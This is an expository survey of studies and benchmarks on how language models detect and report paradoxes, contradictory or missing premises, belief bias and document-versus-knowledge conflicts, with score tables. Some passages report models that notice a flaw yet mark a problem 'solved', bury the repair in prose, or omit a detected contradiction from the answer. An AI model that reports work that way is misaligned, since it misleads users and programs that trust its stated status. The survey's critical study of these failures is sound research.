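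Language models' training data includes many discussions of famous paradoxes, so it is hard to tell whether a model is analyzing a paradox or recalling what others wrote about it. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested models on Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences such as "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining". The sentence could be true, but a speaker can't sensibly assert it. The models correctly ranked such sentences between coherent sentences and contradictions, but their written reasoning relied on a remembered rule about the paradox.

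*ParaSuite* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses newly generated paradoxes. The researchers collected 60 well-known paradoxes from Wikipedia and similar sources and had GPT-4o produce more than 4,900 candidates about language, physics and mathematics. Human reviewers and GPT-4 kept a candidate only if both a statement and its denial followed from the background assumptions. This left 1,917 paradoxes, 1,000 for training and 917 for testing. The researchers also reworded some paradoxes but kept the contradiction, to make memorized answers less useful.

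A model has two tasks. In contradiction identification, it decides whether there is a contradiction and gives two proofs, one that assumes the statement is true and one that assumes it is false. The score is

PCI = 0.5 JA + 0.25 P<sub>1</sub> + 0.25 P<sub>2</sub>

where JA is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> grade the two proofs from 0 to 1. Each proof grade is the best of five attempts. In the other task, called meta-logical explanation (MEG), the model explains where the paradox comes from, for example self-reference or an ambiguous word, and suggests a way out. GPT-4 grades the answers first, and at least two people review its grades.

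The table gives both scores as percentages, with the best explanations first.

| Model | Explanation (MEG) | Identification (PCI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 66.90 | 77.07 |
| GLM-4 | 57.38 | 67.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.05 | 65.88 |
| Claude-3.5 | 53.40 | 64.58 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.93 | 69.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.66 | 66.52 |
| GPT-4 | 49.87 | 69.74 |
| DeepSeek-2.5 | 48.46 | 65.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.81 | 60.00 |
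| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 34.06 | 60.46 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.07 | 55.03 |

All of these models are old by late 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and most of the others from 2024, so the scores don't show how well current models handle paradoxes.

The identification scores are hard to interpret even for the older models. Chen and colleagues kept only items with a contradiction and reported no results on similar items without one, so a program that always answered "contradiction" and proved nothing would score 50, only five points below LLaMA-3.1-8B. A model that got every proof right and every verdict wrong would also score 50.

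The researchers' own grading example shows another problem. The question is whether an omnipotent being can create a task that it cannot complete while remaining omnipotent. The model answered that there was no contradiction, because omnipotence means being able to do everything logically possible and self-contradictory tasks don't count. The graders gave this explanation full marks but marked the verdict wrong, for an identification score of 0.25.

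Marking the verdict wrong is unfair. Thomas Aquinas defended much the same view of omnipotence in the thirteenth century, and on that view there is no contradiction. The expected answer is right only if omnipotence means being able to do anything at all, which isn't stated in the question. The graders had better reason to reject the model's second proof. According to the proof, a being unable to create the task could still complete every task, but the proof lacks a reply to the obvious objection that creating the task is itself something the being can't do. That reply appears only in the model's explanation.

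### Rewarding a model for finding contradictions

Chen and colleagues also trained models on their paradoxes, in two stages. The first stage is ordinary training on worked answers, except that it gives more weight to words that carry more information about the rest of the answer, such as "true" and "false". The weight of a word is 1 + α(I − μ)/(σ + ε), where I measures how much information the word carries about the answer, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of I in that text, α controls the strength of the effect, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

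The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and receives rewards or penalties. It receives a large penalty for denying that there is a contradiction, because the researchers consider this worse than an incomplete proof. It also earns rewards for individual steps. GPT-4o translates each step into formal logic, and Z3 checks it. Z3 is a solver, a program that decides whether a set of formal statements can all be true together. It receives the premises, the steps it has already approved, and the denial of the new conclusion. If these can't all be true, the conclusion follows and the step passes.

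As described, this check has a serious flaw called explosion, in which inconsistent premises let any conclusion pass. The three premises about the parcel can't all be true, and adding "the sender does not own a horse" doesn't change that, so Z3 would approve the conclusion that the sender owns a horse. A proof about a paradox is supposed to reach inconsistent statements, and any step after that would pass, however irrelevant. Checking separately whether the premises were already inconsistent would expose the problem, but Chen and colleagues don't describe such a check.

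The training raised Qwen2.5-7B's identification score from 60.00 to 79.84, above GPT-o1's, and its explanation score from 42.81 to 68.64. The researchers call the trained model ParadoxBreaker-7B. Some of the identification gain may come from a habit of answering "contradiction", since the training penalizes the opposite answer, which is never correct on the test. Chen and colleagues don't report verdicts separately from proofs, so the size of this effect is unknown. The habit wouldn't account for the higher explanation score.

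Chen and colleagues also report gains on other tests, but their tables give different scores for ParadoxBreaker-7B on ARC-C, a set of school science questions. The main table gives 86.17%, while the table that separates the effects of the training stages gives 90.13%. The higher figure matches the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, so someone probably copied it from the wrong column. Both figures are well above the original model's 63.70%. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the score fell from 77.58% to 75.48%.

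### Puzzles that only look paradoxical

Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, ran the kind of control that ParaSuite lacks. One of Bae's examples has three speakers:

- A says that B is telling the truth.
- B says that C's statement is false.
- C says that A's statement is false and B's is true.

The statements refer to one another in a circle, as in a liar paradox, but they have exactly one solution. If B's statement is false, then C's must be true, but C's can be true only if B's is true. So B's statement must be true, which makes A's true and C's false, and this fits what all three said.

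Kripke's stages would never reach this solution. A's value depends on B's, B's on C's, and C's on A's and B's, so none of the three ever gets a value. A solver, or a person working by hand, can find the solution by trying the eight possible combinations of truth values.

Bae gave four open-weight models 56 circular puzzles, each with four to six statements and exactly one solution. Each puzzle also had two other versions with the same solution. One replaced enough of the references with fixed values to break the circle. The other expressed the same conditions as plain logical constraints, without mentioning truth. "Inconsistent" was one of the four permitted answers, and it was always wrong.

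| Version of the puzzle | Answered "inconsistent" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | 45% | 32% |
| Circle broken | 14% | 72% |
| Plain constraints | 9% | 18% |

The plain constraints were the hardest version, but the models rarely called them inconsistent. Their most common wrong answer was that the solution was not unique. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the false reports of paradox. Bae argues that the models treat a circle of truth claims as a sign of contradiction when following the references doesn't settle which claims are true. In a smaller test with self-referential sentences, the models also reported inconsistency less often when following the references did settle the sentences' truth values.

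Bae's wider set included circular puzzles with no solution and others with several. The models answered "inconsistent" for 64% of the real paradoxes, but also for 43% of the puzzles that had a solution. If half of the puzzles were real paradoxes, an answer of "inconsistent" would be right only about 60% of the time. On a benchmark made up entirely of paradoxes, the 64% would count as a success and the false alarms would not appear.

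Gemma-2-9B wrongly answered "inconsistent" to 69 of 112 circular prompts with a single solution, while Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest of the four models tested, did so for 14. Bae notes that closed models and reasoning models trained on similar puzzles may behave differently.

Rewriting the puzzles as plain constraints greatly reduced the false alarms but also cut correct reports of paradoxes from 64% to 16%. Bae suggests giving the rewritten version to a solver instead of to the language model.

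## What language models do with contradictory premises

To handle contradictory premises well, a language model has to detect the contradiction, either stop or choose a way to resolve it, and report it to the user. DeepSeek-R1 did the first two in the problem about Mariah's yarn, but did not mention the contradiction in its answer.

*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) examined these steps in models available at the end of September 2026. In one of its mechanics problems, a beam lies on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. Two heavy loads press on the middle and right of the beam, which makes the left end lift by 3.49 mm. A gauge at the left end shows this lift in the valid version of the problem. The flawed version is identical except that the gauge shows the end has moved down by 2.84 mm. As with the yarn, the contradiction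 appears only after a calculation.

Four models replied to the flawed version in four ways:

- GPT-6-Astra, from OpenAI, wrote that the gauge contradicted the predicted uplift and reported that it could not solve the problem.
- Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, also pointed out the contradiction. It then ignored the gauge, solved the rest and reported the problem as solved.
- Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as confirmation that the left end had stayed down.
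- Claude Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the gauge reading.

### Impossible engineering problems

The main test has 30 pairs like this one, six from each of five kinds of problem. Other flawed versions describe a beam carrying a load heavy enough to collapse it, or a turbine disk spinning fast enough to burst. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million, and outside simulation software confirmed the flaws in three of the five kinds.

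Yang and Wang asked each of the 14 models to solve the problem, without warning that it might be flawed, and to end the reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". They counted a reply as a rejection if it ended with "cannot solve" or left out a required answer. The valid versions test whether a model can do the mechanics and whether it also rejects valid problems.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, out of 30 |
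|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 |

Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 flawed problems between them, although all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11, the model answered a corrected version of the problem and still chose "solved". The other reply gave a number for a state the beam in the problem could never be in.

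An engineer who read these 11 replies would learn about the flaw, but a program that read only the status would miss it. In five cases, the model mentioned the repair only in its prose, although the structured part of the answer had a field for reasons.

Whether these replies are failures is debatable. Eight of the 11 concern the beam, and Yang and Wang acknowledge that ignoring a gauge that disagrees with everything else is a natural repair. Gauges do break, but the contradiction doesn't show that this one is wrong, just as the clash over the parcel didn't show which premise was false. Someone may have written down one of the loads incorrectly. A status of "solved" hides the need to check the gauge and the loads.

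Weaker models mostly failed at an earlier step. In 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 made a calculation that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Haiku 4.5 showed no sign of checking in 21 of the 30. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, and in 5 of those it then gave numbers for the impossible state. Other AI models assigned these labels and no human expert checked them, although Yang and Wang also compared the numbers in the repaired answers with the correct solutions.

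Even the stronger models don't always notice flaws in a problem. On 20 pairs of simpler textbook problems, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 missed 23 flaws out of a possible 60, and they stated the flaw in only 11 of those replies. The comparison shows that a high score on one kind of contradiction may not carry over to other flaws. It doesn't show that models do worse on easier problems, because the simpler set also includes defects other than contradictions, such as missing data.

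A model that can solve a problem may still fail to reject a flawed version of it. Opus 4.8 solved 25 of the 30 valid problems but rejected the flawed versions of only 5 of those 25. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected four times as many flawed problems as Opus 4.8 did.

Earlier evidence points the same way. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 older models on 1,129 flawed problems, each made by slightly editing a sound one. In one, someone spends two thirds of a $6,000 salary on rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives a daughter $700, which would leave minus $200. A reply scored 1 for explaining the flaw properly and 0.5 for a vague or partial explanation. GPT-4o averaged 0.607 on all the flawed problems and 0.624 on those whose original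 version it could reliably solve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, answered 89% of the original problems correctly but averaged only 0.267 on the flawed ones, or 0.276 when limited in the same way. Leaving out the problems they couldn't reliably solve raised these two models' scores only slightly, which suggests that difficult mathematics wasn't the main reason they missed flaws.

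A model can also reject a problem without noticing a flaw. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 valid ones, and each time its only reason was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models rarely rejected valid problems, and when they rejected flawed ones, they named the planted flaw in 275 of 279 cases.

### Changing the permitted answers

"Cannot solve" is an awkward label for a contradictory problem, because a model that has just worked out a corrected version might reasonably classify the problem as solvable. About a day after the first tests, Yang and Wang gave four Claude models the same problems again in two formats. In one, they kept the original choices. In the other, they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, but didn't tell the models to check for flaws.

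In the table, the first number in each cell is for the original format and the second for the new one.

| Model | Pairs | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Both versions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

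The new format sharply increased rejection in every model that had room to improve. This may be partly because it gave models a better way to report flaws they had already noticed. But Opus 4.8 hadn't stated the flaw in most of its earlier misses, and it also rejected all 30 in the new format, so asking about defects probably also led models to look for them. The experiment changed the label and added the two questions at the same time, so it can't separate these effects.

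Despite the improvement, three of the four models solved fewer valid problems in the new format, and Sonnet 5.5 did slightly worse overall. Wrong rejections explain only part of the drop in valid problems solved, since Opus 4.8 solved five fewer but wrongly rejected only two.

When retested in the original format, Opus 5 rejected only 12 flawed problems, down from 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs with the same prompts, though it solved almost as many valid problems as before. Its apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 shrank to 12 rejections against 9. Anthropic may have changed the model behind the same name, or the model's behavior may vary more than three runs revealed. Either way, a single run is a poor guide to how reliably a model will reject contradictory problems. Nobody labeled the new replies, so it is unknown whether they stated the flaws.

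These tests are also narrow. They cover only five families of problems, chosen partly because they were difficult for Sonnet 5, and the models had no calculators or other tools.

### Finding a contradiction in a chain of rules

Mechanics problems require a lot of knowledge besides logic, while *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* uses problems that require almost none. Each problem consists of rules about meaningless random labels, such as "If X0 then X1" and "If X1 then X2", followed by the fact that X0 holds. The model must decide whether the last item in the chain is true and answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate".

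The test included sixteen open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. Seven were instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests but not to reason at length first, and nine were reasoning models. All the instruction-tuned models scored 100% on chains of 128 rules. Most reasoning models scored 95% or more, and the lowest score was 70%. Adding irrelevant rules to a short chain caused some errors, mostly when dozens of rules were added.

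The contradictory problems have only five rules in the chain. In each problem, X0 is given as true and X2 as false, and the model has to determine whether X5 is true. The first two rules and X0 imply X2, so the premises are inconsistent. The model has to work out X2 to find the conflict, because comparing the premises with the question about X5 doesn't reveal it. The benchmark counts "Indeterminate" as correct.

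Six of the seven instruction-tuned models never gave that answer when it was correct, and the other gave it once in 320 attempts. They usually followed the chain and answered "True". The reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama 8B tied for the highest score, though it had the worst score on the longest chains, 70%. Following a chain and checking it for contradictions seem to be different skills.

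The instruction-tuned models' results are less informative than they look, because the correct answer to every problem without a contradiction was "True". A program that always printed "True" would score 100% on the long chains and 0% on the contradictions, almost exactly what these models scored. The reasoning models, by contrast, nearly always answered "True" when the premises were consistent and often switched to "Indeterminate" when they weren't, so the contradiction must have affected their answers.

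Instruction-tuned models were also limited to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, while reasoning models had limits of at least 6,144. A higher limit isn't always enough, though. Gemma 4 12B, which was tested in both groups in slightly different versions, scored 0% with the short limit and 7.5% with the long one.

The position of the contradictory premise had a large effect on some models.

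| Reasoning model | Contradiction before the chain | Contradiction after the chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25% | 60% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 75% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 5% |

Four of these models did much better when the contradiction came last, just before the question, but two others, DeepSeek-R1 14B and a larger-memory setup of Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, did better when it came first. Each figure in the table is based on 20 problems, so the small differences are meaningless. For example, the 95% confidence interval for gpt-oss 20B's 75% runs from 53% to 89%. The study includes no frontier models, and its scores probably don't apply to them, since some of them handled the engineering problems so well.

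### Which answer is correct?

"Indeterminate" is a reasonable answer to the question about X5, but logic doesn't require it. The methods described earlier give different answers from the same premises.

| Method or benchmark | Is X5 true? |
|---|---|
| Classical logic | X5 follows, and so does its denial |
| Bold inference from consistent subsets | Yes |
| Cautious inference from consistent subsets | Neither X5 nor its denial follows |
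| Logic of Paradox | Neither X5 nor its denial follows |
| *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* | Indeterminate |
| Conflict-Aware Fusion, a training method | False |

Bold inference accepts X5 because one consistent subset, the one that leaves out "X2 is false", implies it, and no consistent subset implies its denial. Cautious inference does not accept X5 because the other subsets imply neither X5 nor its denial. In classical logic, a model that answers "True" has made a valid inference, and it can reach that answer by applying the five rules in order, without using explosion.

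A model therefore has to identify which convention the examiner is using. The prompt in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* calls the model "a flawless logical reasoning engine" and lists the three permitted answers, but gives no instructions for conflicting premises. A model might detect that X2 is both derivable and denied, still answer "True" because X5 follows from the rules, and get the same mark as a model that detected nothing. The study acknowledges this problem and doesn't claim to measure whether models detected the contradiction internally.

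A correct answer of "Indeterminate" doesn't prove that the model found the contradiction, because the same answer is natural when a premise is missing. Asking for the two statements that conflict would show whether a model had found the contradiction, even if it answered "True."

### Reporting a contradiction without being asked

The library and yarn problems come from a larger benchmark that tests whether models provide such information without being asked. Li and colleagues built it by planting errors in existing mathematics problems. They made 100 flawed problems for each combination of four kinds of error and three levels of difficulty, 1,200 in all. Each flawed problem is paired with its sound original and with a version that keeps the error but adds an instruction to check the premises. A reply counts as a success only if it identifies the particular flaw and explains it. Another language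 model, o3-mini, graded the replies.

Fifteen models took the test in 2025. These results are representative:

| Model | Reported the flaw unprompted | Reported it when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% |
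| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

No model reported even half of the flaws unprompted, and every model did much better when told to check. Reasoning models weren't consistently better than others. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, had the lowest score unprompted and one of the highest when told to check.

Two of the four kinds of error involve contradictory premises. In the first, the researchers add a premise that directly contradicts an existing one, as in the library problem. In the second, the new statement contradicts something that follows from several premises, as with the yarn. In the other two, they put a mistake in a partly or fully worked solution and ask the model to continue it or to answer a related question. Models were most likely to report direct contradictions. DeepSeek-V3 reported more than 55% of them, against 40.5% of all errors. Models were also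 less likely to report errors in harder mathematics. DeepSeek-V3's overall rate fell from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest.

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning models such as o4-mini often detect a flaw but leave it out of the answer. DeepSeek-R1 clearly did this on the yarn problem. The general pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because an instruction to check may help a model detect a flaw it would otherwise have missed.

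On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 956 tokens for a sound problem and 2,590 for a flawed one. When the prompt told it to check for errors, the figure for flawed problems fell to 1,014. The model seems to have spent much of the extra text trying to reconcile contradictory statements, and to have stopped sooner when the prompt made it acceptable to object.

A different test gives a very different impression of o4-mini. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) described imaginary places by their distances from one another, such as 5 units east and 2 units north. It takes only n − 1 such statements to fix the relative positions of n places, so an extra statement can contradict the rest. The researchers gave each model contradictory descriptions, asked for the direction from one place to another, and told it to answer "INCONSISTENT"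 if the information was contradictory. On 380 such problems, o4-mini gave that answer 98.95% of the time, compared with 58.42% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15% for GPT-4o.

o4-mini scored 4.0% on the first benchmark and 98.95% on the spatial one, so its low score on the first didn't come from a general inability to detect contradictions. It's unclear how much of the difference came from offering "inconsistent" as an answer, because the problems also differed. The first benchmark uses several kinds of mathematical error at three levels of difficulty, while the spatial one uses a single kind of contradiction that the same simple additions always expose. Also, all 380 spatial problems were contradictory, so a program that always answered "INCONSISTENT" would have scored 100%.

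Two studies offer better comparisons for that purpose. Li and colleagues changed only the instruction, and o4-mini's score rose from 4.0% to 74.2% on the same flawed problems. Yang and Wang changed only the reporting format and included valid problems to catch false alarms. Both results suggest that whether a model reports a contradiction often depends on what it is prompted to do. But GPT-4o's 15% on the spatial problems shows that allowing a model to report a contradiction doesn't help much if it hasn't found one.

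### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Questions with missing premises provide some of the clearest evidence that models can notice a defect and fail to act on it. Like questions with contradictory premises, they have no single justified answer. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and made 50 questions about undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"

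Reasoning models typically wrote two to four times as much about the incomplete problems as about the originals. DeepSeek-R1's average rose from 1,226 to 3,246 tokens on the school problems, and it abstained only 16.5% of the time. GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long chain of thought, used about 200 tokens for both versions and abstained on 46.9% of the incomplete ones. But OpenAI's o1, which is a reasoning model, abstained on 55.7%, so reasoning models don't always abstain less often than other models.

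Fan and colleagues then split each chain of thought into steps and had GPT-4o judge whether any step expressed doubt that the problem could be solved. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt on 95.5% of the incomplete school problems, on average by the second step. On the questions with undefined variables, it always expressed doubt but abstained only 6% of the time. When asked only for the value of an undefined variable, a, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

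Part of the gap may come from how the researchers defined suspicion. A chain of reasoning can have more than 50 steps, and a single passing doubt counts. Reasoning models often question themselves even when a problem is sound, and the reported suspicion rates cover only the incomplete problems, so they don't show how much of this doubt was a response to the missing number. Still, the models often returned to the question, guessed at what the user had meant and started again, which is hard to explain if they had noticed nothing.

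Models also pick up this habit easily. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the questions about undefined variables. Afterwards it wrote longer answers to school problems, especially incomplete ones, and abstained less often. The researchers suspect that the habit originates in training that rewards correct answers without limiting their length enough.

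Models may be more willing to stop for a contradiction than for a missing premise. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested this with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The researchers took 100 planning tasks and made each one impossible in four ways, so that the correct response was to refuse. These are the refusal rates for four of the twelve models:

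| Model | Contradictory constraints | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |

All twelve models refused tasks with contradictory constraints more often than tasks with missing information. Their refusals seem selective, because in another part of the benchmark, where a tool failed but a substitute was available, no model refused more than 2% of the time.

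Skill at planning had little to do with whether models refused contradictory constraints. GPT-4o produced correct plans for only 19.5% of a larger set of solvable tasks, compared with 74.5% for GPT-5, but it refused contradictory tasks almost as often as GPT-5 did. Its 78% on the contradictory tasks is also far above its 15% on the spatial problems and its unprompted 11% on the flawed mathematics problems. This is probably because the planning tasks state their contradictions openly, which is how Sun and colleagues explain the models' relative success. A model given two conflicting instructions has much less to work out than one that must add up a series of distances to find a conflict.

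## When premises conflict with learned facts or with other sources

A user might ask an AI, "The Library of Congress has 50 books, and 10% of them are in German. How many are in German?" If this is a school exercise, the answer is 5. If the user is writing an article about the library, the AI should point out that the library has far more than 50 books. If the figure of 50 comes from one document and a second document gives a figure in the millions, the AI should compare the evidence for each.

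In this kind of problem, the premises are consistent with one another but conflict with either another source or the model's stored knowledge, meaning what it can answer from training without a document. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested models on both kinds of conflict. Depending on the task, a model had to answer from a passage alone, answer from its own knowledge alone, or present both answers, so the same reply could be right for one task and wrong for another.

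### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Consider this argument:

- All birds can fly.
- All pigs are birds.
- So all pigs can fly.

The argument is valid, although its conclusion is false. People who reject it because pigs can't fly show belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The bias can also lead people to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is true, as in "All birds are animals, all sparrows are animals, so all sparrows are birds." Replacing "sparrows" with "dogs" shows that this argument is invalid, because the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false.

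*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) presents 5,000 Japanese arguments like the one about pigs. Each has two premises and a conclusion that follows from them but contradicts common knowledge. The researchers asked models whether each conclusion followed logically, yes or no.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, without a chain of thought | 99.6% |
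| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning effort | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimum reasoning effort | 69.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% |

The two GPT-5-nano results come from the same model with different settings for how much it reasons before answering, so reasoning evidently helped. But the correct answer was "yes" all 5,000 times, and a program that always printed "yes" would beat every model in the table, so the high scores don't show that a model can tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, almost always answered "no", which looks like belief bias. The test included no valid arguments with believable conclusions, though, so it is hard to rule out that the model was too strict.

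Nguyen and colleagues also retested GPT-4o on 100 arguments it had misjudged, using different prompts. It got 87% right when told to reason step by step, 76% when warned that the argument might conflict with its beliefs, 65% when the question was only made more polite, and 5% with the original wording. Politeness adds no information about logic, so many of these answers must have depended on small changes in phrasing. A prompt that just made GPT-4o say "yes" more often would also have appeared to fix the errors.

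A better test includes all four combinations of valid or invalid arguments with plausible or implausible content. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that does this. Its "content effect" (CE) averages two differences in accuracy, one between valid and invalid arguments and the other between plausible and implausible ones. The final score is

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

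so a model keeps its full accuracy score only if both differences are zero. A program that always answered "valid" would have the largest possible difference between valid and invalid arguments.

### CounterLogic and its two-step prompt

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, balanced their benchmark, CounterLogic, in a similar way. They started from nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, and generated true statements ("all cats are felines") and false ones ("some cats are not felines"). They put these statements into nine forms of argument to make 1,800 problems. Half of the problems are valid arguments, and half agree with common knowledge.

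Eleven models from 2024 and early 2025 were tested on CounterLogic and five other datasets, with instructions to ignore whether the premises were true. Their accuracy averaged 72% when the content agreed with stored knowledge and 58% when it didn't, a drop of 14 percentage points. An earlier account of the project, Bonagiri (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, reported an average drop of 27%. In the newer results, only one dataset, Hierarchical Syllogisms, has a drop that large.

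Even the 14-point average is rough. Four of the six datasets had no labels showing which problems conflicted with common knowledge, so the researchers used the models' own judgments. In the two KNOT datasets, this labeling gave about 15 conflicting problems for every one that agreed.

Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap much, but its size depended on the form of the argument. It was small for modus ponens and about 32 points for inferring Q from "P or Q" and "not P", which was also the last step in the proof about the sender's horse.

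Joishy and colleagues reduced the gap with a two-step prompt. The model first answers "Is the following statement factually correct?" about the argument's conclusion. In the next turn, it receives the whole argument and judges whether the conclusion follows. Bonagiri describes an earlier version as checking the premises, but the published prompt covers only the conclusion.

This cut the average gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. On Hierarchical Syllogisms, GPT-4o rose from 86.8% to 99.7%. Asking both questions in a single prompt produced no improvement. The researchers think the separate step helps a model keep what it knows apart from what follows logically. It may also help that the model has already called the conclusion false, so a later "yes" can't be mistaken for agreement.

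### One document against stored knowledge

Models usually follow a document that contradicts their stored knowledge if nothing else in the prompt challenges it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In one condition, a sentence with a wrong answer came just before the question. In another, the model first gave its own answer and then saw the sentence, presented as a "new source" that disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

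The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Following the document was often reasonable. Without it, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they gave up a wrong answer. But Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the lone sentence 98.7% of the time even for the best-known third of the subjects. Familiarity made more difference once a model had given its own answer. Claude then switched on 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the best known. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither answer, so its 53.4% doesn't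 mean that it usually defended its own.

The wording of the instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the document every time. The drop to 6% for GPT-5.5 and 8% for Claude shows that these two models could still produce their own answers when the prompt contained the false sentence.

Models are also more likely to accept a contradiction if it is plausible. According to *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), models of that time often rejected counter-evidence made by crudely editing a passage, but accepted it when it was coherent. Sun, Bai and Dredze found a similar pattern in GPT-5.2. In one of their examples, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a passage that attributes them to Mars's gravity is a plausible contradiction, while one that attributes them to a dance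 party is implausible. When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

Some answers marked wrong in that last score may well have been right, because the researchers chose questions with at least two acceptable answers and counted only the model's original answer as correct. GPT-5.2 still failed to follow the instruction. It also made the opposite error. Told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower when the passage gave an implausible, contradictory answer than when the passage matched its original answer.

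Models also seem to rely on stored knowledge in some of the cases where they should be most ready to update it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least likely to change models' answers about facts that are disputed or change over time, and that these traits predicted resistance better than a fact's popularity did. A new document is especially likely to be right about something that changes, such as who holds an office.

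### Two documents that disagree

A second document can help a model a great deal by giving it something to compare. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about invented subjects in the style of various sources. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives a government institute's annual budget as $11 billion, and a piece of fan fiction gives $9.5 billion. Ahdritz and Kleiman prompted models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

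When both documents were present, OpenAI's o3 failed to give the encyclopedia's figure in 2.8% of such cases, compared with 24.3% for GPT-4o. When only the fan fiction was present, the models should have abstained, but o3 and GPT-4o each repeated its figure 99.8% of the time. Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated it 71.3% of the time. In a related test with news articles, Gemini identified the Reuters article as more trustworthy but still declined to answer because the articles disagreed.

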